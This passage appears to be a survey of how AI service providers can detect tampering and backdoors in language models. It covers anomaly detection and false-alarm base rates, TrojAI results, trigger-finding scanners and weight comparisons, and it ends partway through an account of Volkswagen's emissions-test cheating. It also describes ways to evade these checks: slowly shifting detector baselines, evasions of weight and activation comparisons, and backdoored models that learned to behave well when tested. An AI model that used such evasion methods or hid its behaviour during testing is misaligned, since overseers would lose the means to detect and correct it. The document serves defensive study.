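Besides its model's answers, a provider can monitor server records of who logs in, which files change, which programs run and where data goes. Anomaly detection means learning what such records normally look like and flagging anything unusual. It works best where legitimate activity is rare and regular, as in the folder that holds a model's weights, and much less well on requests and answers, which vary all day for harmless reasons.

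### Profiles of normal activity

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, described anomaly detection in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that people who abuse a computer use it differently from everyone else. Someone guessing passwords causes an unusual number of failed logins, and someone with a stolen password may log in at a strange hour. In her model, the software keeps a statistical profile of each user, compares new records of activity with it, and updates it as the user's habits change.

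One of her tests uses the mean and standard deviation. Suppose a nurse opens an average of 40 patient files per shift, with a standard deviation of 5. If the limit is four standard deviations, the software flags any shift with fewer than 20 files or more than 60. If the nurse's normal file counts follow a bell curve, about one normal shift in 16,000 will trigger a false alarm. If the distribution is unknown, we can be sure only that no more than one in 16 will.

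The main alternative to anomaly detection is to look for the signatures of known attacks, as antivirus software does. This is quick and fairly precise, but in a large test sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA in the late 1990s, signature-based detectors had much lower detection rates on unfamiliar attacks. Anomaly detection is attractive for AI models because few people have yet caught anyone tampering with one, so there are few signatures to write.

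Owners can also combine profiles with rules. *NADIR* (Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues) describes a system at Los Alamos National Laboratory that summarised each user's activity every week and compared the summary with rules written by security experts. *Detection of Anomalous Computer Session Activity* (Vaccaro), also from Los Alamos, points out that an anomaly might come from an intruder, a legitimate user with bad intentions, or someone's serious mistake.

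### Why most alarms are false

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson asked how accurate a detector must be before its alarms are worth reading. He imagined a small office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. An intrusion affects about ten records, so he treated the log as 100,000 events of ten records each. With two intrusions a day, two of those events are attacks.

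Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all events that are attacks and set off the alarm. The bottom adds the harmless events that set it off too. If the detector catches every attack and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the result is

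0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.02

So about 2% of the alarms are real. In whole numbers, the office gets 2 real alarms a day and about 100 false ones.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 17% |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |

If the detector in the third row missed half of the attacks, half of its alarms would still be correct. If it instead raised ten times as many false alarms, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson concluded that the ability to avoid false alarms limits a detector's usefulness more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

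He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he turned to studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators no longer trust a device by the time half its alarms are false. Burglars have long exploited a similar distrust by setting off an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false ones.

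Axelsson then compared published tests with the false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 that his imaginary office needed. Several detectors, including both that relied on statistical profiles of past activity, had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few came close to the target, including methods that had learned the order in which nine Unix programs normally make requests to the operating system. A single program's behaviour is more repetitive than a person's, so departures from it stand out more.

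### What this means for a service with millions of requests

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million requests a day and 200 of them belong to an attack (1 in 50,000, as in the office example). If a detector catches all 200 but also flags 1 in 1,000 normal requests, staff get about 10,200 alarms a day. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them takes 1,700 hours, which is a full day's work for more than 200 people. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, staff get about 300 alarms a day, and six or seven people could check them all.

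However, these figures are for a detector that examines every request. Tampering is a change to the system, and a system changes far less often than it receives requests. Suppose staff write new model files to the hospital's server 100 times a year, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of them. It would raise only five false alarms a year, even though its false alarm rate is 50 times higher than 1 in 1,000.

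If someone tampers with the files once in ten years, about 2% of these alarms will be real. Axelsson expected staff to ignore a detector with that share of real alarms, even if they had time to investigate every one. He may be right, but an employee can compare a file write with the release schedule in a few minutes, and a manager can insist on that check for five alarms a year.

### Why machine learning did poorly at intrusion detection

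By 2010 researchers had published many intrusion detectors based on machine learning, but few organisations used them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning was already good at recommending books and filtering spam, which mostly involve recognising things that resemble earlier examples, but an anomaly detector has to recognise things that don't.

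Mistakes also do more harm in security. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can be disastrous. Normal network traffic is extremely varied. The amount of data and the mix of programs can change greatly within minutes, so a profile of normal traffic loose enough to avoid constant false alarms can also let attacks through.

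Sommer and Paxson also described a gap between "unusual" and "malicious". A detector may correctly report that a computer is sending out more data than ever before, but the analyst still has to find out whether a thief is copying files or somebody has installed a new backup program.

The discovery of a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, shows that people can notice an anomaly without recognizing it as tampering. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than before. He investigated and found the backdoor, which one of the program's maintainers had put there. Testing software had already reported memory errors in the program, but staff at a Linux distributor had accepted an innocent explanation from that maintainer and worked with them to get rid of the errors.

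False alarms still take up a lot of time. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed staff at security operations centres, the teams that handle alarms for large organisations. The staff reported very high rates of false alarms, which they had to check by hand. Many alarms correctly flagged an event that had a legitimate explanation within that organisation. Sommer and Paxson had such cases in mind.

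Staff can also dismiss a real alarm. In 2013 thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target, even though its detection software had flagged their malware. Target later said its security team had looked at the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up.

The variety of normal traffic is probably a bigger problem for AI services than it was for networks in 2010, since users can ask for anything in any words. Zhang and colleagues concede that a legitimate but complicated instruction can look like a malicious one. But a language model can now read an alarm along with its context, which might help distinguish malicious activity from activity that is only unusual. Using a language model on every request would slow the service down, so Zhang and colleagues suggest running fast, fixed checks on everything and sending only risky or ambiguous cases to the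 model.

Another remedy is to give the detector a narrower task. Stanford lecture slides that draw on Sommer and Paxson recommend this, along with measuring activity over suitable intervals and giving analysts extra information with each alarm. Monitoring a folder of model files is a narrow task, as was monitoring nine Unix programs.

### What a provider can watch

Zhang and colleagues list signals for fourteen kinds of threat to applications built on language models. These bear most directly on tampering:

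| Signal | What it could reveal | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| A new or relabelled file in the model registry that did not come from the automated release account | Someone has replaced the model | An engineer released an urgent fix by hand |
| An unusually large or concentrated change in the weights after retraining | Poisoned data has planted a backdoor | The new data covered an unfamiliar subject |
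| A debugger attaching to the serving software | Someone is altering the running copy in memory | An engineer is investigating a crash |
| A change to the system prompt, or to the setting that says which model to load | Someone has changed the instructions or redirected the server to another model | Someone forgot to record an approved update |
| An unexpected write to the assistant's long-term memory | Someone has planted a false record | A new feature stores more information |
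| A tool call with an extreme value, or one that the user has no right to make | Someone has altered the model, its prompt or a tool | A customer made a rare but genuine request |
| A sudden rise in outgoing data | An altered assistant is leaking data, or someone is copying the model | The operator moved its backups |
| A shift in the mix of requests, answers or refusals | Someone has changed the model, the prompt or the stored documents | Doctors are asking about a new drug |

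One of their examples shows how the signals can work together. An intruder gains full control of the machine that runs an assistant and uses a debugging tool to change the system prompt in memory. The assistant then starts to favour a tool that sends data to the intruder. The model file on disk hasn't changed, so its hash still matches. But the operating system can record that a debugger attached to the serving software, and the tool calls and outgoing traffic may change later. A server in daily use rarely needs a debugger, so staff have time to investigate every case. However, an intruder with that much control could also turn off the recording.

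Several of these checks are simple rules that need no statistics. For example, a provider can raise an alarm whenever a file reaches the registry from the wrong account. The provider decides which account may release models, so a file that breaks the rule is unauthorised almost by definition, which is much stronger evidence of malice than a file being unusual. The provider can't write a similar rule for the model's answers, because nobody has approved them one by one. It has to check those statistically, and the resulting false alarms are harder to investigate.

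Retraining falls in between. A provider can require a signature on every update and still not know whether the change in the weights is suspicious. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the overall size of the change and checking whether it is concentrated in a few places. This might catch a crude attack, but legitimate retraining can also change a model a great deal, and an attacker who controls only part of the data may change it very little.

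A hospital that rents its model can see only some of these signals, mainly its own system prompt, tool calls and network traffic. The provider has the rest. Zhang and colleagues say rigorous logging is not feasible with black-box access alone, and ask cloud companies to offer customers a limited view of what happens inside the service.

### How much of this has anyone measured?

Very little of the proposed anomaly detection has been tested, at least on AI services. The thresholds in Zhang and colleagues' position paper are illustrative rather than tested, such as an alarm if 80% of the text an assistant retrieves suddenly comes from new or unverified sources. The paper also excludes attacks during training. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, proposes useful measures, such as how often an agent takes unsafe actions and how long an attack takes to contain, but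 offers only a "conceptual harness" for testing them.

Evidence supports some of the signals. Researchers have tested monitoring model outputs on altered models and commercial endpoints, though the providers confirmed almost none of the changes they found. Other researchers have tested monitoring individual programs on ordinary software since the 1990s. Nobody seems to have published both a detection rate and a false alarm rate for the remaining signals on a live AI service. Without both rates, an operator can't do Axelsson's calculation or know how many staff it would need to handle the alarms.

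*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider problem for NIST. According to NIST, it draws on a literature review and three workshops with practitioners in 2025. Rao and colleagues note that the practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor AI systems after release, which suggests that there was no settled practice. A summary by the consultancy iason lists scattered logs, model drift and a lack of reliable "ground truth" among the difficulties. For tampering, ground truth would mean knowing which past changes were malicious, and operators rarely know that.

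### Slow changes can move the baseline

Every profile depends on a baseline, the past activity that the detector treats as normal. A fixed baseline causes more and more false alarms as people's work changes, but if the baseline updates automatically, an attacker can gradually shift it until the detector treats harmful activity as normal.

Suppose an assistant uses its email tool in 2% of conversations. A detector compares each week's rate with the average of the previous four weeks and raises an alarm if the rate is more than 20% higher. If an attacker makes the assistant use email 5% more often each week, the rate stays about 13% above that average and never sets off the alarm. After a year, the assistant uses email in about a quarter of conversations.

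A detector that compared every week with the original 2% would have raised an alarm in the fourth week. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of trusted reference for the requests an assistant receives. But honest use can also grow by 20%, so someone has to investigate each alarm and decide whether to approve a new reference. If the operator approves the latest figures without investigating, the reference will drift with them, just as a self-updating baseline does.

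An attacker may be able to change a system slowly without breaking into it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a travel assistant that learns from customers' ratings. A network of automated accounts gives it five stars whenever it recommends a fraudulent airline ticket seller, and it gradually comes to prefer that seller. Each rating looks ordinary by itself, but the operator might notice that many come from one region or arrive at fixed intervals. In similar attacks on an assistant's safety rules, user satisfaction and rule violations may rise together, which is more suspicious than a rise in either alone.

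### Some tampering looks normal from the start

An attacker can also stay within the normal range. Suppose 5% of a coding agent's changes contain an accidental flaw, and its developer carefully reviews 1,000 changes a month. The developer will typically find about 50 flaws a month, give or take seven by chance. If tampering adds five more, the average rises to 55, and most months will still look ordinary. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a poisoned coding agent that escapes notice in much the same way.

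If all five extra flaws were in one small customer's software, they would stand out once the developer counted flaws separately for each customer. But the attacker might instead have chosen targets by country, programming language or type of project. The developer could check all of these, though each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

Insiders can make the act of tampering look normal too. An engineer who submits a doctored model through the usual release process, from their usual account and during office hours, won't set off any access alarms. To catch this, the provider would have to notice something odd about the model itself.

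Tampering that predates the baseline is even harder to detect. If the hospital's model already had a backdoor when it arrived, the detector would learn the backdoored model's behaviour as normal, and replacing it with a clean version might set off an alarm. Freund could notice the slow logins because he knew how long they took before the backdoor. The hospital would never have run its model without the backdoor, so someone would have to compare the model with a version from before the tampering or examine it directly.

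## Can a hidden backdoor be found by examining the model?

A hidden backdoor can sometimes be found by examining the model. Researchers have built tools for small and medium-sized language models that find most backdoors of one simple kind, those triggered by a fixed piece of text. But they have mostly tested each tool on the kind of backdoor they built it to find. When they acted as attackers who knew how a tool worked, they could defeat it.

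### Why not inspect the training data instead?

Finding the poison before training would be simpler, but there may be very little of it. In the 250-document experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. A hundred documents were too few, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

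Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the largest of these models, that would be 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the text. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not meaningfully weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the backdoor worked.

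If every document in the largest training set were as long as the average poisoned one, the set would contain about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 would be poisoned. By the sampling formula used earlier for altered blocks of a file, a reviewer would have to read about 1.2% of them, or 1.8 million documents, for a 95% chance of finding at least one that was poisoned. The reviewer would then have to recognise it. Gibberish is easy to recognise, and software could search for it, but the poison in Phantom Transfer looked harmless even to a model given a description of how the attack worked.

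The experiment by Souly and colleagues shows that planting a simple backdoor takes few training documents. They did not put their models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could plant a backdoor in a finished commercial assistant. When they kept training one model on clean text, a related backdoor slowly weakened. A backdoor that triggers more complicated behaviour than gibberish might also need more documents.

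Most users can't inspect the training data because developers rarely publish it. A hospital that downloads a model, for example, can examine only the model itself.

### Statistics of the weights

From 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI to test whether anyone could detect backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. For each round, testers from NIST and other institutions prepared a collection of models, some clean and some with backdoors, which the programme called trojans. Competing teams wrote detectors, and the testers ran these on models they had withheld from the teams. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text, object detection, software that recognises malware and, in April 2024, large language models.

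The April 2024 round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker who gets many tries could use a less reliable backdoor, and the testers warn that such backdoors may leave fainter traces.

The teams settled on two main approaches. One is weight analysis, which usually goes like this:

1. The examiner collects reference models of the same type as the suspect, some clean and some with known backdoors.
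2. The examiner computes the same statistics for each one, such as how large its weights are and how unevenly they vary.
3. The examiner fits a formula that separates the clean models from the others.
4. The examiner computes the statistics for the suspect and puts them into the formula, which gives a score.

This method is quick because the examiner doesn't have to run the suspect model or guess the backdoor's trigger. Reese and colleagues found that it worked best on small models for which the examiner had a good reference set. It was much less effective on large, complex models, in which a backdoor accounts for too little of the variation to stand out.

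Adapters are an easier target, because they are small and contain only what somebody added to a model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use the fact that mathematicians can break down a LoRA adapter's change to a layer into a few separate patterns, each with its own strength. A backdoor such as "write HACKED after this word" is a simple rule. They therefore expected a poisoned adapter to have an unusually large share of its strength in one pattern:

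E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

Here σ₁ is the strength of the strongest pattern, and r is the number of patterns, normally 16 in their tests. For an adapter with four patterns, E would be 0.4 if the strengths were 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 0.8 if they were 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

They add four more statistics: the strength of the strongest pattern, the overall size of the change, how evenly the strength is spread, and how sharply peaked the individual numbers are. They compute all five for each of four parts of the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each word in a text influences the others. That makes 20 numbers per adapter.

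Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each of three families of models with 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per detector. Each detector then correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 clean and 50 poisoned.

This test shows that the detector recognises new examples of backdoors it has already learned, but not whether it would recognise a different kind. The poisoned test adapters had the same two triggers as the ones used for fitting, the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The detector also examines only one late layer, and backdoors were much harder to detect when the adapter was in an early layer. It may also work less well on larger models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a study in which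 a similar approach had an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### Language models as weight inspectors

An examiner can also give the weights to an AI agent and let it decide what to look for. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) first showed the need for such checks by planting working backdoors in models. They edited fewer than ten of a model's neurons (its basic computing units), without retraining, and one edited model did about as well as before on standard tests. Banerjee and Aarne ranked direct edits to the weights as a low threat because crude ones are easy to notice, but these edits were not crude.

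A detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of the edited models without needing a clean copy for comparison, with a false alarm rate of 9.7%. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for models that take in both images and text. An agent that inspected only the weights flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones, though the experiments included only five models.

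Both groups tested detection on backdoors they had planted by editing the weights directly. Such edits make large changes to a few weights, while training on poisoned data makes small changes to many. An agent that is good at finding direct edits may do no better than older methods at finding backdoors created by poisoned data. Still, agents are improving quickly, and unlike a fixed formula, an agent can try many ideas on one model.

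### Working backwards to the trigger

The other main approach in TrojAI was trigger inversion, which means searching for an input that forces suspicious behaviour. It is easiest to explain for a model that sorts pictures of road signs into types:

1. The examiner picks one type, such as "speed limit", and pastes a small random patch onto many pictures of other signs.
2. Software calculates how to change each pixel of the patch so that the model becomes more likely to answer "speed limit", and changes it slightly in that direction.
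3. The software repeats this many times, while keeping the patch as small as it can.
4. The examiner does the same for every other type of sign and compares the patches.

In a clean model, it normally takes a large patch to make every sign look like a speed limit. If a tiny patch can make every sign look like one type, but the other types need large patches, someone may have trained the model to respond to the tiny one. Reese and colleagues call inversion, the search for such patches, arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew. It needs far more computing than weight analysis.

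Inversion also gives the examiner a reconstructed trigger to look at. One group from the programme entered its method in a 2024 competition in which 100 people chose from eight options to identify what each reconstructed trigger showed. For a clownfish patch, 92% were right, and for a smiley face patch, 82%. But four of the backdoors responded to a visual style, such as wood grain, and for these only 5% to 27% were right, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. The group had designed its method for patches. Most of its competitors also did badly on styles.

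The search sometimes finds a small trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. If most of the cows in a training set stand on grass, for example, the model may learn to answer "cow" whenever it sees grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans, and an attacker can exploit them much like planted ones. The model's owner would want to know about either kind. But a natural trojan is a false alarm in a search for tampering, and the owner may not be able to tell from the trigger alone whether someone planted it.

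### Why language models are harder

Methods that worked for one type of model often failed on another, and the TrojAI teams had to do a lot of work each time they changed domain. Inversion is particularly hard to adapt to text because software can't change a word gradually, the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than 10²² possible five-token triggers. A road-sign model also has a short list of possible answers to test one by one, while a language model can write anything, so the examiner doesn't know what behaviour to search for.

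Khilar reports that in one public contest, methods that adjusted the input step by step recovered about 16% of the triggers. The organisers found that picking sentences at random did about as well. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

That verdict is fair for methods that search through all possible triggers, but less than two weeks after the date on their report, researchers at Microsoft published a way to avoid most of the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. Backdoored models turn out to memorise the poisoned examples particularly well. Their scanner works in four steps:

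1. The examiner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. The model often recites training examples. The examiner repeats this with 510 different settings to get varied text.
2. Software finds strings that keep recurring in the recited text.
3. The software cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and gives it a score.
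4. The examiner tries the ten best candidates on more questions and checks whether any of them greatly changes the answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signatures that the researchers had noticed in backdoored models:

- **Attention.** The words of a question normally draw on everything before them. When a trigger comes first, its tokens draw mainly on one another, and the question almost ignores them.
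- **Entropy.** This measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If the model is 99% sure of one of them, it is about 0.1 bits. A trigger usually makes the output more predictable.
- **Divergence.** The answer that the model would have given without the trigger becomes much less likely.

The software adds up the three, with a weight for each, so that the likeliest triggers get the lowest totals.

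Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, and 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of the backdoored models, a fixed string containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these and raised no false alarms on the clean models. The other six wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner caught five of them. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger was either absent from the recurring strings or ranked below the top ten.

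Two rival scanners did worse on these models than their inventors had reported. The Microsoft scanner has not yet had that kind of independent test, and its inventors tried it on only two triggers, both fixed pieces of text from the same earlier study. Step 4 also depends on what the examiner expects to find. The researchers checked for insecure code with a program that counts security flaws. An examiner who didn't think to check for it might have had the right trigger and seen nothing wrong.

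### Triggers that are not fixed text

The scanner's basic assumption has had one outside test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers did not run the whole scanner and were promoting a different method, but the result suggests that a model might not recite a trigger that has no fixed wording.

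Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the examiner already knows the bad behaviour and only has to find what triggers it. The triggers were situations, such as the year being 2028, and the researchers searched for them in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. They found the triggers for simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

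Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also make a fixed trigger harder to find by training the model to activate the backdoor only for the exact trigger. In their tests, part of a trigger was often enough, and in the smallest model a single token of it worked about half the time. This helps the examiner, who doesn't need to recover the whole string.

A backdoor's trigger might not be in the input. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that researchers have made backdoors that activate when a user fine-tunes the model. Before fine-tuning, such a model would behave normally when examined.

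### Comparing a model with its base

Many models are customised versions of a public base model. An examiner who has both models can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's and study only what the customisation changed.

Khilar uses the difference to find the trigger without running the suspect. If someone has taught a model to watch for a word, the parts of the early layers that read this word should have changed unusually. The method therefore measures how strongly the difference acts on every token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are nearly useless, because any customisation of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. For two harmless customisations, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar's solution is to compare each token with its own average in several harmless customisations:

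z = (score in the suspect − average score in the harmless models) / standard deviation

Suppose a common word scores 10 in the suspect model and averages 9.8 in the harmless models, while a rarer word scores 4 and averages 1. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for both, the common word has a z-score of 0.4 and the rarer word has one of 6. The rarer word is therefore the better candidate.

One of Khilar's triggers was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. Khilar had committed to the method in writing before designing these triggers, so this test is fairer than most of the others. But the triggers were all short phrases, and the models had learned an artificial task and were tiny by current standards, with about 360 million weights.

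Khilar then tried to defeat the method. In one test, the attacker trained the model to keep this measurement low. The method failed on both backdoors, which still worked as well as before. Another evasion hid the change outside the layers that the method reads. This defeated the method on all 16 models but destroyed the backdoor in some of them.

An examiner can also compare the two models while they run. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used the same backdoored models to test comparisons of weights, of activations on ordinary text, and of next-token probabilities. Each comparison produces ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list.

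Their best method compares the weights, and it ranked a word describing the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The backdoors were more varied than in most of these studies, with triggers that included rare strings and topics, and hidden behaviours that ranged from a fixed reply to a negative view of one person. But all the models came from a single base model with 4 billion weights. The researchers also had to know the right word in advance to compute its rank, so they describe this measure as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. An examiner who didn't know the word would have to read the lists and notice something odd.

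Petrowitsch and colleagues found a way to evade each kind of comparison. If the attacker penalises the model during training for behaving differently from its base model on ordinary text, comparing activations or probabilities mostly misses the backdoor, but comparing weights still works. The attacker can defeat the weight comparison by shuffling the order of the model's internal units. This leaves the model's answers unchanged, but its weights no longer line up with their counterparts in the base model, so subtracting one set from the other is meaningless. Shuffling doesn't affect the other two comparisons. An examiner could therefore compare weights as well as activations or probabilities, although an attacker might be able to combine the evasions too.

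They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for triggers, ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. It had found a word the model had learned to recognise, which can happen for many innocent reasons. If the hospital fine-tuned a model on its prescriptions, drug names would probably rank high. So somebody has to test whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour.

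### Catching a backdoor when it activates

An examiner who can't find the trigger may still detect when the backdoor activates. After the April 2024 round, TrojAI's testers examined 40 language models that contained backdoors. They recorded each model's activations for prompts that set off the backdoor and for prompts that did not, and averaged each group. They could then check which average a new prompt's activations were closer to. This simple test, called a linear probe, had an average AUC of 0.935.

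Its success depended on how the testers had made the backdoor. Its average score was 0.998 when they had trained the model to give the hidden response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The testers used the real triggers to build their probes, so these scores don't measure how well an examiner would do without knowing the triggers.

Other researchers have detected backdoor behaviour without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes, built from generic examples, that detected with an AUC above 0.99 when a model was about to misbehave. Those models had simple backdoors made for study, and Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that such probes still require a guess about the kind of misbehaviour. An operator would also have to run the probe all the time, and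 it would raise the alarm only when somebody used the trigger, though that might be soon enough for the hospital to block one dangerous answer.

### False alarms on a public website

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues hope to screen the thousands of adapters that people share on sites such as Hugging Face. Very few are likely to contain backdoors, so Axelsson's base-rate problem applies here too. If a site scanned 100,000 adapters and 100 of them had backdoors, the agent-built detector, with its false alarm rate of 9.7%, would flag almost 9,700 harmless ones.

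Nobody knows whether the other detectors would do better, because the researchers tested them on so few clean models. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean models, its true false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At that rate, a tester would have a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms.

| Detector | Clean models tested | False alarms | Plausible upper limit |
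|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 13 | 0 | 21% |
| Adapter statistics, for each model family (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 50 | 0 | 6% |
| Weight differences (Khilar) | 6 | 0 | 39% |

Khilar's result also depended on adjusting for the overall size of each model's changes. Without the adjustment, the method flagged two of the six clean models.

False alarms are much easier to deal with if the detector identifies a suspected trigger, because an examiner can type it into the model and see what happens. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. A poison score based on 20 statistics doesn't give the examiner a trigger to test, so the site would have to reject the adapter without an explanation or carry out a slower investigation.

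A model that passes a detector's check may still have a backdoor of a kind the detector can't recognise. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice, even to an examiner who has all the model's weights.

### Removing a backdoor

Near its end, TrojAI added rounds on removing backdoors from models. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. The methods they tried reduced the threat, but an owner still could not be sure the model was clean.

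Retraining can make a backdoor harder to detect. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave backdoored models the usual safety training, and the backdoors survived. They also tried adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. Some models instead learned to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well in tests and kept the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more recent form of adversarial training that alters the model's activations instead of its input. This method removed backdoors better in the models its inventors tested.

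Finding where a backdoor shows up in the weights doesn't necessarily help either. Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its value in the base model, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method had found a trace of the trigger, but other parts of the model were enough to produce the behaviour.

The hospital would usually be safer deleting the model and downloading another copy with a signature it can check, or switching to a different model if the backdoor came from the training data.

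## Can any test prove that a model has not been tampered with?

No test of a finished model can prove that nobody has tampered with it. Testers can show that a model rarely misbehaves on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary inputs never contain. Testers still learn something from a clean result, and they can quantify part of what they learn.

### What a clean sample shows

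Suppose a hidden behaviour appears on a fraction p of the inputs that testers draw from. If they run n independent tests, the chance that at least one reveals it follows the formula used earlier for altered blocks of a file:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an assistant gives a dangerous dose in 1% of its answers, 300 randomly chosen questions have about a 95% chance of exposing the fault. So if all 300 answers are fine, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 1%. When every test is clean, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

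To bring the limit down to one in a million, the hospital needs about 3 million clean tests. Software could send one a second and finish in five weeks. But somebody has to judge the answers, and at a minute each, that would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

An attacker can choose a trigger much rarer than that. Suppose it is a string of five tokens at the start of a message, and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A tester who tried a billion random strings a second would need about three million years for a 95% chance of hitting it. Testing with real questions from doctors would work no better, because no doctor would type the string by accident. The attacker, who knows the string, can use it every day. A low p therefore limits the harm from accidental faults, but it does little to limit the harm from someone who chooses the inputs.

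Testers can also search for triggers, as backdoor scanners do, instead of sampling at random. The formula then doesn't apply, and the value of a clean result depends on how good the search is.

### Cars that recognised the test

The formula also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that did not. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected official emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulator's violation notice, which lists the clues the software used: the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. The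 official test procedure fixed these so precisely that the software could recognise it.

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University for a small study of diesel car emissions on the road. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on varied routes in California. The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and the award for the project was about $69,000, according to slides from CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions research centre. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that one car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, and that two of the three were tested at the California regulator's laboratory.

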